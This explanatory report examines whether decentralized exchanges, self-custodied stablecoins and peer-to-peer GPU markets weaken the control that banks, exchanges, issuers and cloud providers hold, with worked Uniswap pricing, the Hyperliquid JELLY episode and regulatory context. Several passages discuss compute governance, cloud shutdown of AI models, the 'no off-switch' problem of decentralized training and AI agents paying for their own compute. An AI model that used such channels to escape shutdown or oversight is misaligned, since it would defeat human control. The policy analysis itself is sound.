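# Permissionless finance and decentralized computing markets: do they weaken the control of exchanges and clouds?

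## What a chokepoint is, and what it means to need no permission

Most people who move money or rent computing power do so as customers of a company. A bank keeps their deposits, an exchange matches their cryptocurrency trades, and a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services rents them time on its machines. Each of these companies is a chokepoint, meaning an organization or resource that many transactions must pass through, so whoever controls it can identify, refuse or stop users. Since Bitcoin began in 2009, programmers have built alternatives that have no such gatekeeper, or that promoters claim have none. These alternatives are usually called permissionless. A permissionless service is open to anyone who meets its technical requirements, and no operator approves accounts.

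Governments police money largely through banks and exchanges, and some researchers want them to police advanced artificial intelligence through the companies that own the chips it runs on. Both approaches are less effective if users can go elsewhere. Both also concentrate considerable power in a few institutions, which is why the alternatives have defenders as well as critics.

### What a gatekeeper can do to a customer

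A company in this position has up to five powers. It can identify customers, usually by asking for documents, which banks call know your customer (KYC). It can refuse to open an account or carry out an order. It can freeze an asset, so that the customer still owns it on paper but cannot move it. It can cut off a service that is already running. It can also report what it has seen to the authorities. How far each power reaches depends on what the company holds.

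| Organization | What it holds | How it can stop a customer | What it can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Deposits | Refuses the account, blocks a transfer, freezes the balance | Legal identity; both ends of each transfer |
| Centralized exchange | Customers' cryptocurrency | Refuses the account, blocks a trade or a withdrawal, freezes the balance | Legal identity; every trade; the addresses that receive withdrawals |
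| Stablecoin issuer | The reserves behind a dollar token, and special rights over the program that records who owns it | Refuses to redeem tokens, freezes them at a given address | Identity of direct customers; for everyone else, the public trail of addresses |
| Cloud provider | The machines | Refuses the account, limits the number of chips, shuts down a running job | Billing details; type of chip, hours of use, how the chips connect |

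The law places duties on such companies because they are few and easy to find. In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network issued guidance in 2013 on who has these duties. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as classifying businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, while ordinary holders, and miners who spend what they have mined, are only users. The duties fall on the intermediary, and two users who deal directly with each other have no intermediary.

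### One payment, from a bank account to a rented GPU

Suppose someone with money in a bank wants to rent a GPU for a week. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip used to train and run most AI models. They can pay a cloud provider by card, and the bank, the card network and the cloud provider can each decline the payment. Paying with cryptocurrency takes more steps, and when the money starts in a bank, there are more points at which someone can refuse.

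The bank can block the transfer to the exchange. The exchange, which is the on-ramp here (a service that turns bank money into cryptocurrency), can refuse to open an account. If it opens one, the customer buys a stablecoin, a token meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. At this stage the exchange still holds the tokens and the customer has only a claim on the exchange, which can refuse to let the customer withdraw them.

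A blockchain is a public record of transactions to which entries can only be added. Many computers maintain it together, following a shared procedure to agree on the order of entries. An account on a blockchain belongs to whoever knows its private key, a secret number used to sign each transfer. A wallet is the program or device that keeps the key and signs transfers, and nobody has to apply for one. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that control over the funds follows from possession of the key, with no need for a verified identity. Holding the key oneself is called self-custody.

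The exchange no longer controls the tokens, but the issuer still has some control. A stablecoin is itself a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that the network's computers execute as written, and the contracts of the two largest issuers, Circle and Tether, let the issuer freeze an address. Allen and colleagues note that both companies do freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. Nobody on the underlying network has a comparable power. The network charges a fee, and any one of the computers that add entries may leave a transaction out, but another can then include it. Allen and colleagues use the term "censorship resistance" to mean that a user can always get a valid transaction onto the record in reasonable time.

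The last case is the seller of computing. A large cloud provider usually requires an account and a conventional means of payment. Some services accept cryptocurrency directly, and Qu and colleagues give the example of OpenRouter, through which customers pay to use language models. *The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and proposes that GPU owners register their hardware on a blockchain with its price and performance. Software agents would bid from their own wallets, and smart contracts would allocate the machines and settle the bill. No company would stand between the buyer and the chip's owner, but the owner could still switch the chip off. Qu and colleagues use the term "choke point" for this kind of dependence. An AI agent with plenty of money still runs on a particular host or identity-checked account, and shutting that down stops the agent.

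The bank and the on-ramp matter only for money that begins as a bank deposit. A person who earns cryptocurrency directly needs neither, nor does a program that sells a service and is paid into a wallet. The issuer and the owner of the machine are still involved.

A GPU rental market far too small to train a leading model may still be large enough to run one, provided the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Parameters are the numbers that determine a model's behavior, and training adjusts them using a large body of data. Running a model, or inference, means using the finished model to compute an answer from an input. According to Allen and colleagues, training a model of 100 billion parameters or more can take tens of thousands of GPUs working in parallel, whereas 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips are enough to serve DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

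### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Writers on the subject often use "decentralized" for several things at once. Four of them need separate names.

A service needs no approval if nobody decides who may use it. It has no custodian if users keep their own assets, so that nobody else can withhold them. Its transactions are hidden if outsiders cannot work out the sender, receiver or amount. It has many independent suppliers if a customer refused by any one of them can turn to others.

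A company might run a website where thousands of unrelated people rent out their GPUs. This service has only one of the four properties, many independent suppliers. A customer must still open an account, which the company can refuse, and pay in advance into a balance that the company holds. The company's database records every machine rented and every hour used. A court order served on the company reaches all the suppliers at once.

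A stablecoin in one's own wallet has no custodian and requires no application, but it has a single supplier, and anyone can see its transactions. Blockchains are public by default, as Allen and colleagues stress, and hiding anything on them takes additional cryptography, such as that used by the privacy coin Zcash. This makes holders easier to identify, because an exchange that knows its customer also knows the address to which that customer withdrew, and anyone who learns the address can follow the tokens from there.

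*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that most arrangements for pooling GPUs also keep at least one center. In some, all machines synchronize their copies of the model through one server; in others, an organization assigns the work, monitors the machines and manages resources. A single team can therefore halt a job even if thousands of people own the hardware. The paper distinguishes distributed training, in which one company trains a model across several of its own sites, from decentralized training, in which many contributors take part and no central body coordinates them. Only decentralized training could weaken a gatekeeper's power to refuse access.

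### Why chips look like a good place to exercise control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, makes the fullest case for governing AI through hardware. It describes AI systems as the product of data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and no one can recall them once they are public. The US government, for example, tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. The paper derives four properties of compute from this.

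Compute is detectable. The clusters that train leading models contained tens of thousands of chips when the paper appeared, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Facilities of that size need permits and power connections, and they show up in satellite images. The paper acknowledges two gaps. An owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what its machines are computing.

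Computing power is excludable. Anyone who wants to use AI chips must own them or rent them from someone who does, and whoever holds the chips can keep others out, if necessary by disconnecting the network or the power. Hackers can get in, but the owner can expel them after noticing them.

Computing power can be measured. An inspector can count chips, look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, and express the computing that went into a model as a number of arithmetic operations on real numbers, or FLOP. A law can then set a threshold. No such measure exists for researchers' talent, another input to AI.

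Finally, few companies supply computing power. In early 2024, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPU design, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing outside China.

These properties would let a government see who is building powerful systems, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules. Cloud providers are central to enforcement. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring them to check who their large customers are and to report very large jobs. They also suggest that a provider could shut a model down at once if investigators can trace harmful output to it. In a 2023 essay in Asterisk magazine, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity relays a precedent from Lennart Heim,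 a lead author on the 2024 paper. After the US government declared the Silk Road drug market illegal, it identified the data centers hosting the site and forced them to take it offline.

Sastry and colleagues propose controls on industrial-scale computing only, and would leave consumer hardware alone. A training run at their example threshold of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million on a commercial cloud at the prices of the time. They also accept that controls on compute work poorly against small deployments, especially when the model's parameters are already public. The controls were therefore not meant to reach someone running an open-weight model on a few GPUs, whether the GPUs belong to a cloud, a stranger or the user. Permissionless markets matter to the proposal mainly if they can assemble much more computing power than that.

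### The worry about lost control and the worry about too much of it

Critics of permissionless computing worry especially that it would weaken excludability. In the fully peer-to-peer training network that Kryś and colleagues describe, new machines would join without approval from any central authority, other machines would check their work through cryptographic proofs, and the network would reorganize itself and carry on when a GPU dropped out. They call this the "no off-switch" problem, and add that as of mid-2025 no training protocol had become fully decentralized, though developers had made it a stated goal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the concern and cites a more radical objection from Mueller, a skeptic of compute governance. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over distributed computing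 infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

Excludability survives in such a market because each owner can still unplug the machine, but more people must refuse before the customer goes without. If each of *n* owners independently turns a given customer away with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do so is *p* raised to the power *n*. A single cloud that refuses nine times in ten keeps the customer out 90 percent of the time. With twenty such owners, the figure falls to about 12 percent. This calculation depends on the owners' refusals being independent. If all twenty list their machines on the same website, accept the same token or rent space in the same data center, a single decision can shut the customer out of all their machines, and the figure goes back toward 90 percent.

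The *Asterisk* essay estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on laptops would take about 10,000 MacBook Pros for a month. The laptops would cost about $24 million, while the actual training run probably cost $4 million to $12 million when the model came out. Methods have improved a good deal since 2023, but Kryś and colleagues still expected large companies to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any technique that makes scattered hardware more useful and apply it to far more hardware.

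The same facts also raise the opposite worry. If a few firms can cut anyone off from money or computing, those firms and whoever can give them orders hold a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in their own paper that companies may capture the regulator, that governments may use central control to suppress dissent or entrench existing inequalities, and that a remote switch that disables chips is a target for attackers. They observed that cloud and chip companies did not at the time seem to use their position for political ends, "though perhaps they will in the future".

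"Whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier," write Toth and Oprisa (2026) in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*. Both work for Spheroid Labs, which develops a decentralized protocol, so they have an interest in the claim. Kryś and colleagues, who have no product to sell, name some of the same benefits: a counterweight to the largest companies, and a way to train on private data without its owners handing it over. They decline to say whether decentralized AI is good or bad on balance. The parallel argument for money is that a bank can in effect confiscate a deposit by blocking every payment from it, and that a censorship-resistant network prevents this.

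The two camps disagree partly about values, specifically how much to trust the people who would hold the power to refuse. They also disagree about facts. If permissionless channels carry little activity, or depend on the companies they are supposed to replace, then both the fear of losing control and the hope of escaping it are exaggerated.

### Four questions to ask of any such channel

The parties who can still refuse a user include not only the operator of the core program but also the on-ramp provider, the token issuer, the company that runs the website, the people who can change the code, and the server host. For example, a program on a blockchain may accept every valid transaction while the website that nearly everyone uses to reach it turns some users away.

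For money, a channel's capacity is measured by the volume of trade and the size of order that the market can absorb before the price moves against the buyer. For computing, the first measure is the stock of chips, which analysts often express in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Whether that stock is good for training or only for running models depends on how many of the chips are free and how fast the connections between them are. Advertised capacity can differ widely from capacity in use.

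A permissionless system's dependencies can bring back a chokepoint that its design removed. A decentralized exchange (a trading venue run by programs on a blockchain, where users trade from their own wallets) may do most of its business in a stablecoin that one company can freeze. A peer-to-peer GPU market rents out chips that came through the concentrated supply chain described above.

Several of these channels have faced sanctions, prosecutions, lawsuits or the withdrawal of companies they relied on. Use may then collapse, move to a similar service, or dip and recover, so a dip in one service does not by itself show that users gave up. A record of how a service fared under such pressure is better evidence than a protocol's description of itself, but newer services, especially in computing, often have little record yet.

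## Uniswap and Hyperliquid: trading without a regulated exchange

Someone who keeps a stablecoin in their own wallet can trade it for another token straight from the wallet on a decentralized exchange, or DEX, without going back to a centralized exchange. Uniswap, which started on the Ethereum blockchain in 2018, is the largest DEX for spot trading, the immediate exchange of one token for another. Hyperliquid, which opened in 2023, leads in perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on an asset's price without owning it. Uniswap's core is a set of programs that nobody, including the company that wrote them, can alter or switch off. Hyperliquid runs on its own blockchain, maintained by a small group of operators who have already shut down a market.

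### How Uniswap prices a trade from a pool

A conventional exchange pairs a buyer with a seller. On Uniswap a trader deals with a pool, a smart contract that holds two tokens. Anyone can add tokens to a pool and earn a share of the fees that traders pay. The contract needs a rule for how much of one token to pay out for the other, and in Uniswap's early versions the product of the two balances has to stay the same. If the pool holds *x* units of ether and *y* units of the stablecoin USDC, then

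*x* × *y* = *k*

where *k* is a constant. Suppose a trader sells *d* units of ether to the pool. The ether balance rises to *x* + *d*, so the USDC balance must fall to *k* / (*x* + *d*), and the trader receives the difference:

USDC paid out = *y* − *k* / (*x* + *d*) = *y* × *d* / (*x* + *d*)

Before the sale, the pool's price for a tiny amount of ether is *y* / *x*. If the whole order went through at that price, the seller would receive *d* × *y* / *x*. The actual payment is smaller by the fraction *d* / (*x* + *d*), so this percentage loss depends only on the size of the order relative to the pool.

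This example compares selling 100 ether, worth $200,000 at a market price of $2,000 each, into two pools of different depth. The figures exclude fees.

| | Deep pool | Shallow pool |
|---|---|---|
| Ether held before the sale | 10,000 | 500 |
| USDC held before the sale | 20,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| *k* | 200 billion | 500 million |
| USDC paid for 100 ether | 198,020 | 166,667 |
| Average price per ether | $1,980 | $1,667 |
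| Loss against the market price | $1,980 (1.0%) | $33,333 (16.7%) |
| Pool's price for ether after the sale | $1,961 | $1,389 |

Uniswap's second version, from 2020, also takes a fee of 0.3 percent of what the trader puts in. This reduces the payments to about 197,430 and 166,250 USDC, so the fee in the shallow pool is tiny compared with the price impact.

After the sale, ether costs $1,389 in the shallow pool and still about $2,000 elsewhere. Another trader can buy the 100 ether back out of the pool for 166,667 USDC and sell it elsewhere for $200,000. The first seller's loss becomes the second trader's profit, and the pool returns to its starting balances. Only this kind of trading keeps a basic pool's price in line with the outside market, much of which consists of centralized exchanges.

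The shallow pool can therefore handle a large amount over time, even though it handles any single order badly. Ten separate sales of 10 ether, each made after other traders have restored the price, would bring in about 196,000 USDC, a loss of 2 percent.

Most of the money in these simple pools does nothing, because it stands ready for prices that ether may never reach. Uniswap's third version, from 2021, lets depositors limit their money to a range of prices between a floor *a* and a ceiling *b*. Inside the range the rule becomes

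(*x* + *L* / √*b*) × (*y* + *L* × √*a*) = *L*²

where *x* and *y* are the tokens actually deposited and *L* is the square root of the old *k*. The extra terms make the pool behave as if it held much larger balances. To match the deep pool in the table between $1,800 and $2,200, depositors need only about 465 ether and 1.03 million USDC. That is roughly $2 million doing the work of $40 million. If the price leaves the range, those deposits stop trading and the depth disappears.

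### An order book kept by validators

A perpetual future is a contract on the price of an asset, with no expiry date. A trader might put up $1,000 as collateral and open a $10,000 position in bitcoin. A 5 percent rise in bitcoin's price earns $500, and a 5 percent fall loses $500. When losses nearly use up the collateral, the exchange closes the position, which traders call liquidation. Because the contract never expires, its price could drift away from bitcoin's. To prevent this, buyers regularly pay sellers when the contract trades above bitcoin's price, and sellers pay buyers when it trades below.

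Like a stock exchange, Hyperliquid matches these contracts through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. If the best offers to buy are for 5 bitcoin at $60,000 and 10 more at $59,990, someone who sells 8 gets $60,000 each for five and $59,990 each for three. The amount that can be traded near the current price depends on traders who can cancel their offers at any moment. VanEck's *The On-Chain Trading Market* (2026), a marketing paper from a company that sells crypto investment products, attributes most of the volume to algorithmic trading and more than 20 percent of it to the top 20 traders.

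Hyperliquid keeps its order book on its own blockchain. Validators run the computers that add entries to it. They lock up the network's token, HYPE, as a stake and vote in proportion to it, and a block becomes final once validators with more than two-thirds of the stake have signed it. They process every order, cancellation and liquidation. They also supply the reference prices used in calculating the payments between the two sides and in deciding when to liquidate a position. Every few seconds each validator publishes a price computed from quotes on Binance, OKX and other exchanges, and the system takes the median weighted by stake. Most of those exchanges are centralized, so Hyperliquid's traders still depend on their prices.

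Opening a new market on Hyperliquid doesn't require a company's approval either. Under HIP-3, anyone who stakes 500,000 HYPE can open a perpetual market, VanEck reports. At the end of June 2026 the token traded at about $65, so the stake was worth more than $32 million. This still meets the definition of permissionless, though few people could afford it.

### How the validators closed the JELLY market

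In March 2025 the validators used their power in a way that most users had not expected. JELLY was a minor token on the Solana blockchain, with a total value of about $10 million. On March 26 a trader on Hyperliquid sold short roughly 400 million JELLY at a little under one cent each, a bet of about $4 million that the price would fall. The trader then withdrew collateral, which triggered a liquidation. The position was too big for the order book to absorb, so it passed to a vault in which Hyperliquid users pool their money to quote prices and take over failed positions.

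Meanwhile, buyers elsewhere pushed the token's price up several times over, which was easy because so little of it traded. With a short position of that size, the vault lost $4 million for every one-cent rise. Its paper loss passed $10 million, and the same day Binance and OKX announced their own JELLY futures, which threatened to push the price higher.

The validators then voted to remove JELLY from the exchange. They closed all positions at $0.0095, about the price where the trader had opened the short and far below the market price at the time. The vault ended the day with a profit of about $700,000. The Hyper Foundation, which supports the network, promised to compensate users who lost money because of the decision, except for addresses it had flagged.

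The vote can be defended, because the trader appears to have deliberately exposed a vault holding other people's money to losses, and paying out at the manipulated price would have rewarded that. Gracy Chen, who runs Bitget, a competing centralized exchange, compared Hyperliquid with FTX, the exchange whose 2022 collapse left customers' funds $8 billion short. A majority of the stake was enough to end a market and set the price at which all positions in it were closed. At the time the network had fewer than two dozen validators, and the foundation's own validators held a large part of the stake. Hyperliquid afterwards limited the vault's exposure and moved votes on removing assets onto the blockchain, where outsiders can see them. Its validators kept the power to remove assets, and VanEck still listed the concentration of validator power among the risks in May 2026.

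No comparable vote is possible in a Uniswap pool. If someone manipulates the price of a token there, the depositors take the loss.

### How much trading has moved

Estimates of the DEXs' size differ because they calculate market share differently. *Hyperliquid and DEXs Break the Top 10* (Okoth, 2026) summarizes a widely cited March 2026 report by CoinGecko, a company that compiles cryptocurrency data. According to the report, the DEXs' share of all spot trading rose from 6.9 percent in January 2024 to 13.6 percent in January 2026, as their monthly volume rose from $95.9 billion to $231.3 billion. Their share of perpetual futures trading rose from 2.0 to 10.2 percent.

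The Block's *DEXs capture record 24% of spot crypto trading as CEX volumes sink* (2026) gives a much higher figure for July 2026, 24 percent, up from 17 percent a year earlier. The 24 percent is the ratio of DEX volume to centralized exchange (CEX) volume, not the DEX share of all spot trading. For every $100 traded on CEXs, $24 was traded on DEXs, so the DEX share of the combined volume was 24 / 124, or about 19 percent.

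That conversion accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two figures. The figures are also six months apart, and the two companies count different sets of exchanges. One CoinGecko study compared the ten largest DEXs with the ten largest centralized exchanges, and CoinGecko warned that this choice would make its ratios differ from other providers', according to Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Trading* (2025). Blockworks' *DEX-to-CEX Spot Volume Ratio* chart compares DEX trading on eight blockchains with trading on seven centralized exchanges. It leaves out MEXC, Gate and KuCoin, which CoinGecko ranks among the ten largest.

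Estimates of the ratio of decentralized exchange (DEX) volume to centralized exchange volume in November 2025 differ by data provider. CryptoPotato's *DEXs Hit All-Time High of $419 Billion Volume Despite Market Corrections* reports a CoinGecko ratio of 21.2 percent, while The Block's *Crypto exchange volume drops to $1.6 trillion in November, lowest since June* gives 15.73 percent. The Block's article also quotes $397.8 billion of DEX volume from DefiLlama, which is about 25 percent of the $1.6 trillion in its headline. A trend within one provider's series is therefore more reliable than a comparison between providers.

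| Month | Compiled by | DEX volume as a percentage of centralized volume | The same figure as a share of all spot volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Block | 15.7% | 13.6% |
| November 2025 | CoinGecko | 21.2% | 17.5% |
| July 2026 | The Block | 24% | 19.4% |
| September 2026 | CoinGecko | 24.9% | 19.9% |

The July record came as volume fell on both centralized exchanges and DEXs. CoinDesk Data's *Exchange Review July 2026* (2026) found that combined spot and derivatives volume on centralized exchanges fell 23.9 percent to $3.76 trillion, the lowest since November 2023. Spot volume on DEXs fell 9.8 percent to $176 billion, the lowest since September 2024. The DEXs gained share because their volume fell more slowly. The Block also mentions better software for finding the best price across pools, and attributes part of the centralized exchanges' decline to people losing interest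 in crypto altogether.

The DEX share of spot trading has so far not dropped back since trading recovered. In September 2026, centralized spot volume rose 27.3 percent to $1.13 trillion, while DEXs handled $279 billion, or 19.8 percent of the combined total, according to EconoTimes' *DEXs Accounted for 19.8% of Combined CEX and DEX Spot Volume* (2026). CryptoPotato's *Pump and Uniswap Dominate 2026 Token Listings* cites a CoinGecko figure of 19.9 percent, up from 16 percent in January on the same series. (The March report gave 13.6 percent for that January, so even one company's figures vary with its method.) Uniswap accounted for $14.6 billion of the $52.4 billion traded on DEXs in the most recent weekly count, from EconoTimes' *Decentralized-Exchange Volume Rises 18.59% to $52.42 Billion* (2026) on November 20.

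CoinGecko's *2026 Q2 Crypto Industry Report* (2026) counts $1.7 trillion in perpetual futures volume on the twelve largest DEXs and $12.7 trillion on the ten largest centralized exchanges for April to June 2026, which puts the DEX share at about 12 percent. Hyperliquid had more than 40 percent of the DEX volume in June. On July 1 it had $9.3 billion in open interest, the total value of contracts not yet closed, second to Binance's $22.1 billion.

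About a fifth of spot trading and an eighth of perpetual trading now take place on DEXs. The permissionless part is smaller, because some of the trades come from customers of centralized companies. CoinGecko recorded its highest ratio, 37.4 percent, in June 2025, and ForkLog attributes the surge mainly to the link between PancakeSwap, a DEX similar to Uniswap, and Binance Alpha, a service of the largest centralized exchange. Binance was sending its own customers' orders to PancakeSwap's pools, and it could still identify those customers and refuse them.

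### Why turnover is not spending power

Trading volume counts the same money each time it trades. The twelve largest centralized exchanges processed nearly $21 trillion of spot trades in 2025, according to CFOtech US's *CoinGecko report says stablecoins dominate CEX trading* (2026), while their reserves stood at $225.4 billion at the end of February 2026. Each dollar held corresponds to about $93 of trading in the year. VanEck reports that the decentralized exchange Uniswap has $3.6 billion in deposits and more than $8 billion in weekly volume, so its deposits turn over more than twice a week.

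Perpetual futures inflate trading volume further because volume counts the full size of each position. A trader who puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 position adds $10,000 to the day's volume when opening it and about as much when closing it. Twenty such round trips in a day produce about $400,000 of volume from $1,000 of collateral.

Some of the trading is also artificial. In wash trading, one person takes both sides of a trade, or several people trade in a circle, to make a market look busy. Airdrops create another motive for artificial trading on DEXs. In an airdrop, a new exchange gives its tokens to early users, often in proportion to how much they traded, so people trade to qualify, which the industry calls farming. VanEck found that perpetual volume on DEXs rose 30 percent in September 2025, almost entirely because of trading on one exchange, Aster. Without the farming there, volume would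 have fallen 15 percent.

Open interest is harder to inflate than volume because an airdrop farmer has to keep collateral tied up while a position is open. Among the large DEXs, Hyperliquid had 42 percent of perpetual trading volume in June 2026 and 66 percent of open interest at the end of the month. Its rivals therefore had a lot of trading but relatively few positions that traders kept open. CoinGecko says Hyperliquid regained its lead partly because the rivals' airdrop campaigns ended.

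Even genuine volume may be in assets of little use to someone who wants to buy goods or computing. According to Binance's research arm, meme tokens, which people buy as a joke or a gamble, made up 17 percent of DEX trading in September 2026, and tokenized stocks, which track company shares, made up 11 percent. The meme-token share ranged between 6 and 53 percent during 2025, according to *Kraj dominacije meme tokena*, an article about those figures in the Croatian business magazine Lider.

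Depth is therefore the relevant measure for a person or program with money to convert, and the pool formula gives a quick estimate of it. A sale loses about 1 percent when it equals 1 percent of the pool's holdings of that token. To keep the loss near that level, a $200,000 sale of ether needs a basic pool with about $40 million across both tokens, or a much smaller one with its deposits concentrated near the current price. Ether, bitcoin and the main stablecoins trade in pools deep enough for this. For most of the millions of tokens on Uniswap, an order of a few thousand dollars would move the price sharply, whatever the exchange's total volume.

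### Who can still refuse a trader

Most people reach Uniswap through a website run by its developer, Uniswap Labs. In July 2021 the company removed more than 100 tokens from the site, including tokenized versions of stocks, but the pools stayed open and other programs could still trade with them. Since 2022 the site has also blocked wallets that a blockchain analytics company links to sanctions or crime, though this filter doesn't affect people who deal with the contract directly.

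Hyperliquid does not serve customers in the United States, and its website restricts access from there. Payward, which owns the Kraken exchange, plans to offer perpetual futures on Hyperliquid to Americans through Bitnomial, an exchange it owns that US regulators already supervise. Asianet Newsable's *HYPE Climbs As Hyperliquid Gets A Regulated Gateway* describes an upgrade, so far running only on a test network, that would let a market's operator restrict trading to a list of approved users. The feature is optional, and Hyperliquid says existing markets will not change. If the plan goes ahead, the same blockchain will host both markets that require identity checks and markets that do not.

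Both exchanges also depend on tokens that other companies control. In May 2026 USDC became Hyperliquid's official stablecoin under a deal with the US exchange Coinbase. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze it on either exchange, whatever Hyperliquid's validators or a Uniswap pool's program would allow. In a Uniswap pool that pairs ether with USDC, only the USDC is exposed to this risk, and a pool of two tokens that have no issuer avoids it.

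Neither exchange pays out bank money. To spend their tokens, traders still need a seller who accepts them or an off-ramp, a service that exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary currency. An off-ramp can refuse a trader just as an on-ramp can. DEXs therefore let users change what they hold without anyone's approval, but the same companies still control conversion into bank money.

### The law in the European Union and the United States

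The European Union's main law on the subject, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation of 2023 (MiCA), requires companies that run trading platforms, exchange tokens or hold them for customers to obtain a license. The last transitional period for existing companies ended on July 1, 2026, and Binance withdrew its application shortly before then.

Under Recital 22 of MiCA, services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary" should fall outside the regulation, but the rules still apply when only part of a service is decentralized. The regulation does not define "fully decentralised", and recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not operative rules. There is a good case for exempting a pool contract that nobody can change. A company that runs a website, chooses which tokens appear on it and blocks some wallets looks much more like an intermediary, even when the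 trade takes place in such a pool.

Hyperliquid has a weaker case because its validators and foundation have shown that they can intervene. The exception also applies only to MiCA's rules, and MiCA does not cover financial instruments. Derivatives such as perpetual futures generally count as financial instruments under the EU's older securities law, which has no equivalent passage on decentralized services.

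The United States has no general exemption of this kind. Its regulators have brought individual cases, usually against whoever ran the website or organized the business. In 2023 a federal court held Ooki DAO, a group of token holders who jointly governed a trading program, liable for offering unregistered leveraged trading and ordered its website shut down. In September 2024 Uniswap Labs paid $175,000 to settle a case with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the derivatives regulator, over tokens with built-in leverage that users could trade through its site. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock markets, closed its own investigation of Uniswap Labs in February 2025 without bringing a case. The prosecutions over Tornado Cash, a program for mixing cryptocurrency, have tested whether someone who only writes the software can be liable.

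CFTC chairman Michael Selig told a conference in Washington on November 19, 2026 that platforms offering perpetual futures must follow the same rules as other derivatives exchanges, even if they run on a blockchain. *CFTC chair outlines two paths for Hyperliquid's US entry* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that he ruled out special exemptions. A platform can register as an exchange or work with one that is already registered. According to Coin Insider's *CFTC Chair Says Hyperliquid Could Enter US Through Exchange Registration or Partnership*, registration entails market surveillance, measures against manipulation, record-keeping, governance and customer protection, often with separate licenses for clearing trades and handling customers' accounts. A network that anyone can join has no obvious party to take on those duties, but a partnership with a registered exchange provides one.

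Neither the CFTC nor the Securities and Exchange Commission had announced any enforcement action against Hyperliquid by then, according to UA.News' *CFTC chair*. Singapore put the platform on its investor alert list in the second quarter of 2026, and Hong Kong's securities regulator added it to a list of suspicious trading platforms in November, citing its lack of a license. These lists warn investors but don't stop the validators from processing orders.

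Established exchanges still complain about Hyperliquid, but they have started to cooperate with its developers. In May 2026 CME Group and Intercontinental Exchange, which run two of the world's largest futures businesses, called for an investigation into possible manipulation and sanctions violations on the platform. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, later complained that Hyperliquid made no identity checks and that nobody knew who was trading there. On October 29 Intercontinental Exchange announced an agreement with Trade[XYZ], a company that develops perpetual markets on Hyperliquid. Under the plan, which still needs regulators' approval, Intercontinental Exchange would run regulated versions of those markets for Trade[XYZ], with customer identification and controls against money laundering.

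## USDT and USDC in self-custody: dollars that the issuer can freeze

Many trades on Uniswap and Hyperliquid end in a dollar stablecoin, usually USDC from the American company Circle or USDT from Tether in El Salvador. Once the tokens are in the trader's own wallet, the trader keeps access to them even if an exchange refuses withdrawals or goes bankrupt. But Circle and Tether can still freeze them, even if they have never dealt with the owner.

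### How an issuer can block a wallet it does not run

The tokens in a wallet exist only as a balance recorded for its address in the issuer's smart contract. When someone pays 50 USDC, their wallet signs an instruction, and the contract moves 50 from the payer's balance to the payee's. Before doing so, it checks a blacklist that only the issuer can edit. If the payer's address is on the list, the transfer fails.

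*CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021), a comparison of conventional and blockchain-based finance, explains that a blacklisted address cannot send USDT or USDC but can still receive USDT, though not USDC. Tether can also set a blacklisted balance to zero and create the same number of new tokens for someone else, such as the victim of a theft. A freeze does not affect any bitcoin or ether in the same wallet, as Daodu (2026) points out in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*.

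### From a request to a blocked balance

A freeze usually begins outside the issuer, when a victim, an exchange, the police or a blockchain analytics company traces money to an address on the public record. Someone then asks the issuer to freeze the address, and may back the request with a warrant, a court order or a sanctions listing. If the issuer agrees, it signs a transaction that adds the address to the blacklist. The network processes this like any other transaction, and the balance can no longer move.

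On November 9, 2026, Tether blacklisted five Ethereum addresses holding about 24.35 million USDT, all in one block, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026).

The legal process can take far longer. In July 2023 hackers drained Multichain, a service that moved tokens between blockchains. The US Department of Justice obtained a seizure warrant, and in October 2023 Circle blacklisted three of the hackers' addresses, which held about $63 million in USDC. Cryptonews' *Multichain Wins Ruling to Freeze $63M in Stolen USDC* reports that the department failed to identify the hackers and lifted the warrant, which left Circle without a legal basis for the freeze. In 2025 Multichain's liquidators persuaded a New York bankruptcy court to order Circle to keep the addresses blocked while the court decided whether to recognize their case.

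Tether requires less formal process before it freezes an address. It freezes addresses on the sanctions list of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and it has sometimes frozen an address before it was listed. In April 2026 it froze more than $344 million at two addresses on information from OFAC and US police. The next day, OFAC listed them as belonging to Iran's central bank. These details come from Tether's own announcement, which The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026) summarizes. The company says it works with more than 360 law enforcement agencies in 73 countries.

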